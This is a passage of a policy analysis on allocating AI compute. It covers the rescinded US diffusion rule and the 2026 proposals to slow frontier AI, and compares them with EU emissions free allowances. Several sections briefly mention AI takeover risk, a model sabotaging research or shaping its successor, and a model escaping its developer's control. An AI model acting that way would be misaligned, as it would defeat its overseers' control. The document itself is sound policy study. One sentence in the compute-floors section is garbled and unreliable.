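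The security conditions had little to do with model safety. They required a company to guard its weights against theft but exempted deliberate publication, so the company could post the same weights online for anyone to download, whatever the model could do.

In its case for the rule, BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist in mass surveillance. It also argued that the same models would bring large economic and social benefits if approved operators used them under secure conditions. BIS chose to address the dangers by trying to keep chips and weights away from hostile governments and criminals, and it left the safety of what approved companies built to other policy.

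### Nothing for doing better

Operators that met the security standard got a higher cap on chips, but one whose guards could respond in five minutes instead of 15 would have received no extra chips. As in Bornstein and colleagues' model, operators had no reason to exceed the standard except to reduce the risk of failing an audit.

The reward for approval would have been very large. In a country that had used up its ceiling, an operator without approval could get little beyond small exempt orders, while an approved one could buy up to 320,000 chips. The annual attestation and the power to revoke approval also made the reward depend on later conduct. Jensen and co-authors found this kind of condition more effective than help given in advance.

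Compliance with these conditions looks easier to measure than AI safety, since an assessor can see whether a server room has windows. But most of the evidence would have come from the operators, and a company could have left a diverted shipment out of its own February and August reports. On-site inspections and location checks were meant to guard against this. How well they would have worked depends on how many inspectors BIS could send, which the conditions did not specify.

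The rule offers little evidence about litigation because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind it, exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies. A regulator dividing compute at home might not have this protection.

### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips concerned, attacked the rule when it came out, and the European Commission complained that it restricted some EU member states but not others. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations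 with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The same department had defended the rule four months earlier under a different president, and it had not seen the rule in operation before changing its mind. It objected mostly to the country ceilings and the paperwork. A domestic cap could avoid the complaint about second-tier status, which applies to any quota that depends on where a company is based, but it would still face the complaint about burden.

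There is better evidence that officials could administer the gate than that it would have worked. BIS has approved validated end users since 2007 under an older programme, first for factories and other users in China and later in India, and it extended the idea to data centres in October 2024. The committee has also removed some of these users. In September 2025, BIS (2025) announced the removal of the Chinese units of three chip manufacturers, Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, a notice to exporters, records that the government had created separate filing codes for universal and national validated end users under the diffusion rule.

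Nobody knows how many operators would have improved their security to qualify, how many would have given up, or whether the conditions would have reduced smuggling. Some operators may have begun to prepare between January and May 2025, but those that expected the new administration to drop the rule had good reason to wait.

### What replaced the quotas

The withdrawal left the law inconsistent for 18 months because the May 2025 announcement did not remove the rule's text. In August 2026, BIS's regulations still included instructions for exporters to calculate the computing power they were sending to each country with a ceiling. In place of the quotas, BIS first issued three guidance documents, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises. One advised companies on spotting buyers who might divert chips, and another covered the use of chips to train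 AI models.

In January 2026, BIS introduced a different kind of quota when it agreed to consider exports of some advanced chips to China case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covered chips below set limits on processing and memory speed, including Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, the seller had to show that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau would be no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States, so it could raise its quota only by selling more at home. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to keep out prohibited users. Again, the conditions were pass-fail and concerned who would use the chips.

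BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule also abolished the validated end-user status for data centres and the controls on model weights. The new rule has no general country ceilings, but exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100s.

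This control does not apply below 12 million TPP, and above that BIS decides case by case. The cut-off gives operators a reason to split up their capacity. BIS anticipated this. The total includes data centres that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. A data centre that later starts serving such companies above the limit needs permission even for chips it already has.

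The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-owned buyers. For the United Arab Emirates, the exception covers only transactions among entities that the government has approved in advance. This keeps part of the diffusion rule's pass-fail approach, but the government now lists approved entities instead of publishing a standard that any operator could try to meet.

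The change from counting chips to controlling who rents them also raises a legal problem. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. If the new rule reaches court, judges may have to decide whether the power to control chip exports includes the power to control remote use of the chips. A domestic cap would face a larger legal problem, since export law does not cover a US developer's ordinary use of chips at home. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development inside the United States would therefore need another legal basis to be binding.

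## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI in the United States

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how fast developers build more capable AI. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to do this. Several groups and companies have since proposed rules for the United States alone. Most of these rules limit what each developer may do with its own compute or AI models. Unlike the cap described earlier, they don't divide a national total, so allowing one developer more doesn't leave less for its rivals.

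Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation. A government could slow every developer regardless of safety, or require safety without slowing developers that meet the standard. Several of the proposals slow all developers equally, so safety affects neither a developer's eligibility for compute nor the amount it receives.

### A pause, compute floors and a limit on newer models

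In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, set out four options for slowing frontier AI. It thinks the government could already order companies to slow down with little preparation, though some options may need an act of Congress.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The project sees the pause as a stopgap.

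Its next option sets minimum shares of compute for particular uses. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the figures. The company would also have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, because either would let compute used to serve customers contribute to research.

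Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. If a company used this compute to make its models more capable, it would supply all the compute and share the results with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's real code because the code would leak, which would make their work less useful. The project would therefore start with a floor of about 5 per cent and allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. It would raise the floor once the research was producing safety progress without much capability progress. A lost compute by sharing a safety method with B under a safety-weighted share of a fixed pool, but under the floor it has to share and loses nothing by doing so.

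Under these floors, Developers A, B and C, with 40, 35 and 25 units of compute, could use 2, 1.75 and 1.25 units for capability research, whatever their safety scores. A developer that doubled its supply of chips could double the compute it used for that research. The project would adjust the percentages as it measured how capable the models were becoming, but an absolute limit would deal with growth more directly.

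Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap capability research at, for example, 15 per cent of a company's compute. Each company would log every computing job, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capability research and 19 per cent serving customers. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress as AI takes over AI research, by about a year. They don't expect this delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

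Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, but some safety work would then have to compete for the 15 per cent. They admit that they can't define the category precisely, and Leicht thinks such limits look fairly easy to game.

The AI Futures Project's third option restricts which models companies can use for AI research. For example, a company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a much larger one once AI does most of the work. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. The project recommends choosing either this limit or the compute floors, neither of which depends on how safe a company is.

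### A ceiling on assessed risk

In August the AI Futures Project thought its fourth option was probably the best, if a government could run it well. Each company would have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent AI takeover, below a set level, for example 1 per cent a month. Several outside assessors would study each company from the inside and estimate its risk over a coming period. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

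Suppose three assessors have weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6 per cent. The weighted average is 0.92 per cent, so the company passes. If the regulator could swap the largest and smallest weights for this company alone, the average would rise to 1.22 per cent and the company would fail. Fixed weights prevent this, although a government could still appoint assessors whose views it already knew.

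The type of average matters too, since estimates of rare disasters can differ a hundredfold. If three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.01, 0.1 and 5 per cent, the ordinary average is 1.7 per cent and the company fails. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root, is 0.17 per cent, and the company passes easily. The ordinary average is more cautious because one alarmed assessor can stop a company, but the company then knows which assessor to pressure.

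The ceiling is a pass-fail rule in form, but a company can stay under it by slowing down, so safer methods let it move faster. Suppose each unit of compute spent on capability research adds 0.02 percentage points to the monthly risk at A, 0.04 at B and 0.05 at C. With a 1 per cent ceiling, B can use 25 of its 35 units for this research and C can use 20 of its 25. If B makes its methods a tenth safer, each unit adds 0.036 points and B's limit rises to 27.8 units. The ceiling therefore treats B much as a weighted rule with g = 1 would, except that A and C lose nothing when B improves.

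A gets no such reward, because the ceiling would let it use 50 units and it has only 40. A could even let its methods become a quarter riskier without having to slow down. B's improvement doesn't reduce its risk if it uses the whole gain for more research, because its risk then returns to 1 per cent a month.

The project expects the ceiling to encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient. In a simple model, a company would switch to such an algorithm only if the ceiling would otherwise limit it to less than a tenth of its compute. Under a looser ceiling, it would make more progress by running the riskier algorithm with less compute.

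The 1 per cent figure comes from an example with made-up inputs. In it, three companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates all programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way at 75 per cent. The project supposes that the ceiling could cut this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and calculates that each company could then run a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. It calls this enormously high compared with aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

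A monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk. If their risks are independent, three companies at 1 per cent a month reach a combined 40 per cent after about 17 months and 66 per cent after three years, and a fourth company would add to both figures. If going slower did nothing but cut each month's risk in proportion, the companies would need about 46 months instead of 18, and the overall chance of a takeover would still be 75 per cent. The ceiling reduces the total only if companies use the extra time to make each step safer, as the project hopes.

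### Favouritism

The AI Futures Project also lists many reasons to doubt the proposal it favours. The estimates are judgements, so the system needs competent assessors and a government that listens to them. Companies will press the assessors to find their AI safe, and a weak version of the ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game. A company could satisfy the ceiling by keeping its risk low this month while neglecting research that would take years to produce results. The estimates might also leave out the harm done when a competitor steals a model or trains its own on the model's output.

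The project's last worry is a hostile government. Officials who dislike a company can call its safety case unconvincing, and nobody can prove they were biased. A rule that sets the same compute percentages for every company gives them less room to do this. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but the project thinks investigators would catch this more easily because compute records are less open to interpretation.

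A uniform percentage can still affect companies differently. If at least 70 per cent of the compute a company uses had to serve customers, a company with 100 units but customers for only 30 would have to cut its total use to about 43, while a company with plenty of customers could keep using all of its compute. Officials could choose the percentage to hurt a particular developer, but they would have to do so publicly and apply the same percentage to developers they favour.

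A safety-weighted share would be more vulnerable to favouritism than the ceiling. A hostile regulator can stop a company under a pass-fail rule only by declaring that the company failed, and the company will object. Under the weighted formula with g = 1, the regulator could cut A's allowance from 51.8 units to 48.9 by lowering its score from 0.9 to 0.8. A would find it hard to show that 0.8 was unreasonable. B and C would have no reason to support A's complaint, because they would receive the units A lost.

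By the end of November, the project's own blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Westover also warns that regulators or auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

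Some of Westover's other objections apply only to a narrower rule that blocks models when companies want to release them. For example, thieves can steal algorithms from a company that has released nothing, and waiting until a model is dangerous may leave too little time to stop. The August ceiling partly avoids these problems because it would also cover a company's internal work. Westover would prefer to keep models out of AI research until they are six months old, or to cap compute for AI research at zero or at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026. The 10 per cent cap would not rise as companies bought more chips.

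### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, submit their models to government or licensed testers, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These rules would produce information about safety, and the testing principle would also let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

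The fourth principle is a waiting period. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait, which would otherwise be the same for careful and careless companies.

The fifth, on pacing, would let regulators block the training or release of models above certain capability levels if their safeguards have not kept up, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Safety decides eligibility here, but the requirement rises with capability. If A's safeguards were good enough for the third level and C's only for the first, A could build a more capable model than C. This would come close to a weighted rule if there were many closely spaced levels, but with only a few, a company would gain nothing by improving its safeguards until it reached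 the next level.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes something similar. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, it would judge safety mainly by whether people can monitor what the model is doing. A company can calculate perplexity, but OpenAI expects that interpreting the safety standards will take some judgement. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September despite a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards.

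### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review the developers regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger.

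The government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the incidents leading AI companies have recently disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion.

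Safety affects eligibility under Anthropic's bill only at the extreme, so a company just short of the limits would have the same rights as the safest company in the industry. The pass-fail threshold described earlier requires a developer to show that it is safe enough before it receives any compute, whereas the bill lets a developer go ahead unless the government persuades a judge that its model is dangerous. Because officials can't stop anyone by themselves, the bill protects companies from a hostile administration much better than a risk ceiling would. However, a dangerous model could stay in use during the lawsuit.

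### Prices and incentives

A government could also auction permits to use compute. This would suit a cap on total compute, and the regulator would not have to work out base shares, because each company would bid for what it wanted. But an auction gives the compute to whoever will pay most, regardless of how safe they are. It might even favour careless developers, since a company that spends less on safety has more money left for bids.

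A regulator could correct for this by multiplying each bid by the bidder's safety score. If B had a score of 0.6 and bid $5 million per unit, and A had a score of 0.9 and bid $4 million, the weighted bids would be $3.0 million and $3.6 million, and A would win. This would be a safety-weighted rule with money added, and it would have the same scoring problems.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues also prefer incentives to bans. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. Only after companies passed that point would the government encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want any policy to avoid penalising cautious developers or creating a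 regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power. They also aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

None of these proposals gives a company more compute for a higher safety score, though the risk ceiling comes closest. The AI Futures Project's list of other possible designs includes taxes and subsidies as tools and risk assessments as a possible target for them, but it doesn't combine the two. A tax on assessed risk would reward a company for becoming safer even when it was already below the ceiling, where the ceiling itself gives no further incentive.

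| Proposal | What it limits | What safety decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, compute floors or limit on newer models (AI Futures Project) | How companies use their compute and models | Neither eligibility nor amount |
| Cap on capability research (Larsen and Dean) | Share of a company's compute | Neither |
| Risk ceiling (AI Futures Project) | Assessed risk per month | Eligibility in form, speed of research where the ceiling binds |
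| Waiting period (Amodei) | Use of new models in AI research | Neither |
| Blocking models without matching safeguards (Amodei, OpenAI) | Capability | Eligibility, level by level |
| Anthropic's draft bill (Baker Botts) | Models that threaten extreme harm | Eligibility, if a judge agrees |
| Auctioned permits | Total compute | Neither |

### Too weak, or too convenient for Anthropic

Some critics think Amodei's plan would achieve too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the waiting period but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants an immediate pause and then a slowdown agreed with China, because making the risk very small would take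 many years. In August the project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a domestic rule can't gain much more time than that.

Amodei replies that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining it. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. As evidence, he cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its real policy.

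Other critics believe the proposals would help the companies that make them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that regulating frontier companies lets incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Another critic it quotes accuses Anthropic of missing its own schedule and then asking the government to make competitors wait. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also raises the suspicion that the companies are acting in their own interest, but points out that self-regulation has failed under competitive pressure before, as at Boeing with the 737 Max. This supports binding rules even if the companies asking for them have selfish motives.

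In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. His main answer has been for Anthropic to act first, by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and testing a 14-day waiting period on itself. Lifland's estimates suggest that the training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, while a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would put off full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic could still lose customers because of the six-week delay, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

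Whether the waiting period favours anyone depends on which models have to wait. Suppose company A finishes a new model on day 0 and company B finishes an equally capable one on day 90. If every company has to wait 90 days after a big advance on its own earlier models, A can use its model in research from day 90 and B from day 180, so A keeps its lead. If only models that advance the whole industry have to wait, B's model is exempt because A's already exists. Both companies can then start on day 90, and A loses its lead. This second version would benefit a company that was behind, so a company that was ahead would give something up by proposing it.

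The draft bill is easier to interpret as self-interested. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it would make a federal suspension very hard to obtain. A few weeks after it became public, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every AI rule. An incumbent seeking only protection would probably not ask for that.

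## Free emission allowances in the European Union

Since 2013 the European Union has used a formula that compares companies' performance to give away some of the allowances in its Emissions Trading System (ETS), a carbon market that opened in 2005. The system caps the greenhouse gases that power stations, factories and some other emitters may release. A company must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and can buy allowances at government auctions or from other companies. Most industrial plants also receive some free, because governments worry that a carbon price would drive production to countries without one. According to the European Commission's *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* (2026), free allowances will continue to cover about 75 per cent of industry's emissions on average.

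### From benchmark to allowance

A plant's free allocation comes from four numbers multiplied together:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × exposure factor × correction factor

The benchmark is the level of emissions per tonne of product that regulators treat as good performance. López Hernández (2026), in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for the European Parliament, counts 52 product benchmarks and two fallback benchmarks for heat and fuel. Each starts from the average emissions of the cleanest 10 per cent of plants. For float glass, the flat glass used in windows, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) puts that average at 0.412 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of glass in 2021 and 2022. The original benchmark was 0.453, so the best plants had improved by about 9 per cent in 14 years. The Commission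 applied the same yearly rate over 20 years, a reduction of about 13 per cent, and set the benchmark for 2026 to 2030 at 0.394, so even a typical plant in the cleanest tenth now gets slightly fewer free allowances than it needs.

The law limits the total reduction in a benchmark over those 20 years to between 6 and 50 per cent, so a benchmark can differ greatly from what plants emit. The cleanest newsprint mills emit an average of 0.018 tonnes per tonne of paper, but their benchmark is 0.149, about eight times as much.

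Output means a plant's past production. Since 2021, authorities have adjusted this figure if the plant's two-year average production rises or falls by at least 15 per cent. The exposure factor is 1 for industries that the Commission considers likely to move abroad, and 0.3 or less for the rest. Steel, cement and a few other industries face a further reduction that grows until 2034, when a charge on imports will have replaced their free allowances.

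The law reserves 57 per cent of all allowances for auction. If claims for free allowances exceed what is left, the Commission multiplies every claim by the same correction factor. López Hernández reports that the factor reduced industry's free allowances by close to 14 per cent on average between 2013 and 2020. From 2021 to 2025 the claims did not exceed the limit, so the factor was 100 per cent. The factor keeps the total within a fixed limit, as does the denominator in the formula for safety-weighted shares.

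### Two glassworks

Suppose two glassworks each make 200,000 tonnes of float glass a year. The cleaner one emits 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of glass and the older one 0.55. Both receive 0.394 × 200,000 = 78,800 free allowances, because the formula does not depend on a plant's own emissions. The table shows how many more allowances each must buy.

| | Cleaner plant | Older plant |
|---|---|---|
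| Emissions (tonnes) | 80,000 | 110,000 |
| Free allowances, no correction | 78,800 | 78,800 |
| Allowances to buy | 1,200 | 31,200 |
| Free allowances, correction factor of 0.9 | 70,920 | 70,920 |
| Allowances to buy | 9,080 | 39,080 |
| Allowances to buy if the cleanest tenth are exempt | 1,200 | 39,080 |

Without the correction factor, and at €80 per allowance, the cleaner plant pays €96,000 and the older one pays almost €2.5 million. The €2.4 million difference is the market value of allowances for the 30,000 tonnes that the cleaner plant does not emit. The correction factor adds about €630,000 to each bill and leaves the difference unchanged.

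The last row applies a rule now in force, which exempts the cleanest 10 per cent of plants under each benchmark from the correction. The cleaner glassworks would qualify, and its advantage would grow to about €3.0 million. Because the pool is fixed, the exemption would mean a deeper cut for the other plants.

Apart from that exemption, the reward for being clean comes from the carbon price. Each tonne the older plant stops emitting saves it €80, whatever its rank, and costs the cleaner plant nothing. Under the safety-weighted rule, by contrast, all the compute developer B gained came from A and C.

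The benchmark would reward the cleaner plant even if the plants couldn't trade allowances. With 78,800 allowances each, the cleaner plant could make 197,000 tonnes of glass and the older one only about 143,000, because the cleaner plant uses fewer allowances per tonne. A safer AI developer doesn't use less compute to serve each customer, so a compute benchmark would give it no advantage, and a regulator would have to add safety to the formula separately.

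A benchmark also needs enough plants. Five installations made up the cleanest tenth for hydrogen in 2016 and 2017. With three AI developers, developer A alone would make up the best tenth, so each improvement it made would tighten the standard used to set its own next allowance.

### A condition on a fifth of the allowance

In 2023 the EU added pass-fail conditions, which first apply to the allowances for 2026 to 2030. The European Commission's *Guidance on conditionality of free allocation* (2024) explains the main one. Larger companies in the EU must have regular energy audits, in which an expert looks for ways to save energy. A plant loses 20 per cent of its free allocation if its operator has not carried out the recommendations that auditors made from 2019 to 2022. The ETS is thus a mild version of the combined design, since a plant that fails keeps 80 per cent of its free allocation.

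An operator can ignore a recommendation if the investment would take more than three years to pay for itself, or if it has cut the plant's emissions by an equivalent amount in another way. Recommendations that save no energy in the industrial process, such as new lights in the offices, don't count. An operator is also exempt if the investment exceeds 5 per cent of the plant's annual turnover, 25 per cent of its annual profit, or half the yearly value of the allowances it would otherwise lose.

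For either glassworks, the 20 per cent comes to 15,760 allowances a year, worth about €1.3 million, or €6.3 million over five years. Because of the cost exemption, neither would have to spend more than about €630,000 on any one recommendation. The penalty is therefore at least ten times the cost of each measure it enforces, which is a very strong incentive. But the measures pay for themselves within three years, so a well-run company might have taken them anyway.

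The condition is also pass-fail, so an operator that carries out nine of ten recommendations loses the same 20 per cent of its free allowances as one that carries out none. An operator can recover allowances in later years by finishing the work.

The operator supplies much of the evidence. It declares whether it was required to have an audit, and where national law sets no method, it can use its own accounting rules to calculate an investment's payback time. A sworn statement from senior management may serve as proof, though an outside verifier checks it. If a company never had a legally required audit, the ETS authority does not cut its free allowances and leaves any penalty to the energy efficiency authority.

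The auditors made their recommendations before the EU adopted the condition, so companies had no reason then to press them to make fewer recommendations. In the next round, companies will know that every recommendation could reduce their allowances, and they usually choose and pay the auditor. A safety assessor whose findings determined how much compute a developer received would face the same pressure.

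Under a second condition, plants in the dirtiest fifth under each product benchmark also lose 20 per cent of their free allowances unless they have an approved plan for reaching climate neutrality. The Council of the EU estimated that this would affect about 500 plants. Parliament had wanted to require a plan from every plant, with cuts of up to 50 per cent for those without one. Under the final text, a plant that fails both conditions still loses only 20 per cent, so a plant that has failed one gains no allowances by meeting the other.

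Some plants have forfeited allowances under such conditions. A provisional deal in November 2026 would give 28 million of these allowances to industries that use the heat and fuel benchmarks, instead of retiring them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. If all 28 million came from 20 per cent cuts, the plants that forfeited them were originally due about 140 million.

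The Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) argues that the conditions have so far given industry "only a very limited incentive" to cut emissions. In July 2026 the Commission proposed stricter ones from 2031. Companies would have to invest in the EU at least the value of their free allowances. They would receive 80 per cent of the allowances each year if they had an approved plan, and the last 20 per cent only after a verifier had confirmed the investment and a significant cut in emissions. The task force, an environmental group, objects that a company could take the 80 per cent and never invest, because it would have to return those allowances only if it moved abroad. The last 20 per cent might not arrive until 2037. Jensen's work on subsidies pointed to the same weakness in rewards that developers receive before anyone checks what they do.

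### Measuring emissions

Each operator writes a plan for measuring every source of its emissions, which the national authority must approve. Most operators multiply the fuel they burn by its carbon content, while some measure the gas in the chimney. For the largest fuel streams, the rules generally require operators to measure the quantity of fuel to within 1.5 per cent. At the end of the year, an accredited verifier hired by the operator checks the emissions report. A company that hands in too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances.

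In a 2010 study of Irish companies, Jūratė Jaraitė, Frank Convery and Corrado Di Maria estimated that taking part in the EU's emissions trading system cost the largest emitters a few cents per tonne and small ones up to about €2.

Free allocation takes more work because regulators need to know the emissions of each product, not just each site. When one part of a plant sells heat to another, the Commission's method can produce negative emissions, which it counts as zero. In the 2026 update, the Commission left some plants out of seven benchmarks, including those for ammonia and hydrogen, because it couldn't separate the plants' emissions precisely enough.

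Free allowances also depend on how a product is defined. The Commission extended the hydrogen benchmark to hydrogen made by splitting water, and the cement benchmarks to alternative binders, only in 2024. Before that, a company that switched to a cleaner process could lose free allowances. A safety score based on today's methods might similarly penalise a developer that found a safer method.

### The Borealis case

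The correction factor for 2013 was originally 94.27 per cent, and it fell each year. Borealis, OMV, Dow, Esso and other companies had received fewer free allowances than they expected, and they challenged the calculation in Austrian, Dutch and Italian courts, which referred the question to the EU's highest court. In April 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) declared the factor invalid because the Commission had included some emissions in the pool that it should have left out. This hurt the companies, since it meant the pool had been too large. Carbon Pulse's *EU court declares invalid ETS free allocation for 2013-2020* reported that heavy industry could lose up to 105 million allowances through the correction.

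The Court gave the Commission ten months to fix the calculation and protected the allowances that the Commission had already handed out. *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/126* (2017) lowered the factor for 2013 to 89.21 per cent and also lowered the factors for later years. The new factors took effect in March 2017, so companies had received four years of allowances under the faulty ones. If a court changed a safety score after developers had used their allowances, a compute regulator could also leave past allowances in place and correct only later ones. But in four years, a developer could train several generations of AI models on compute that it should not have had.

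Companies also challenged the benchmark for hot metal, the liquid iron used to make steel, but the Court left it in place in *Borealis And Others* in September 2016. These lawsuits disputed numbers that applied to many plants at once, not a rival's emissions. A safety-weighted share would give each developer reason to dispute both the common numbers and its rivals' safety scores.

Industry has had more success through politics. The 2026 benchmarks reduced free allocation by more than 16 per cent on average compared with 2021, and cut the heat and fuel benchmarks by 34 per cent. Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania asked the Commission to freeze the old values. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, praised the Commission for keeping to the rules in the face of "continuous attacks". The Commission adopted the new values in June, but by July it had proposed raising the heat and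 fuel benchmarks. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* explains that the increase would be as large as possible without triggering the correction factor. These benchmarks, which were supposed to measure performance, would therefore depend on the number of spare allowances.

### The effect on emissions

Free allowances should in theory make little difference to how much a company emits. For each tonne it emits, it gives up an allowance it could have sold, whether it bought that allowance or got it free. Aleksandar Zaklan tested this in a 2023 study of power producers, most of which stopped receiving free allowances in 2013. The study found no effect on the emissions of these producers as a whole.

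The fall in total emissions is therefore weak evidence of the benchmarks' effect. Emissions covered by the ETS are less than half their 2005 level, and SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025* reports that industry's emissions fell by 3.3 per cent in 2025. Those figures also reflect the carbon price, cheaper renewable power and changes in production.

Free allocation affects how much companies produce, since more output can bring more free allowances. From 2013 a plant lost half of its free allowances if its output fell below 50 per cent of its past level. Frédéric Branger and colleagues found in 2015 that cement companies had shifted production between plants to keep them above that threshold, even though demand was low. Basing compute allowances on past use could likewise encourage developers to run computing jobs they don't need.

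### Borrowing the benchmark for AI

Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade proposal counts output in operations, and its benchmark is the power each operation should need. A company that needs half that power per operation could run twice as many operations on the same allowance or sell what it didn't use. Bornstein and Bedi expect AI companies to move abroad if they have to pay for allowances, so they would give the allowances away, as the EU does for the same reason.

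They prove that a company would run fewer operations under the scheme than without it. In their model, more operations make an AI system perform better, but each one costs money. The company chooses

operations = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Here a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of the allowance for it, and k sets how quickly errors shrink as operations increase. Without the scheme, b is zero. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company runs 10 units of operations without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. A tax of b per operation would have the same effect.

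The free allowance does not appear in this formula, so in the model, as in Zaklan's study, it doesn't change what companies do. It only affects who gains. In this example the company gains if it receives more than about 8.3 units free. But if every company received that much and wanted to use only 7.1, they would all try to sell and the price would fall. The model also holds each company's power use per operation fixed, so it can't show that the scheme would achieve its purpose of making companies more efficient.

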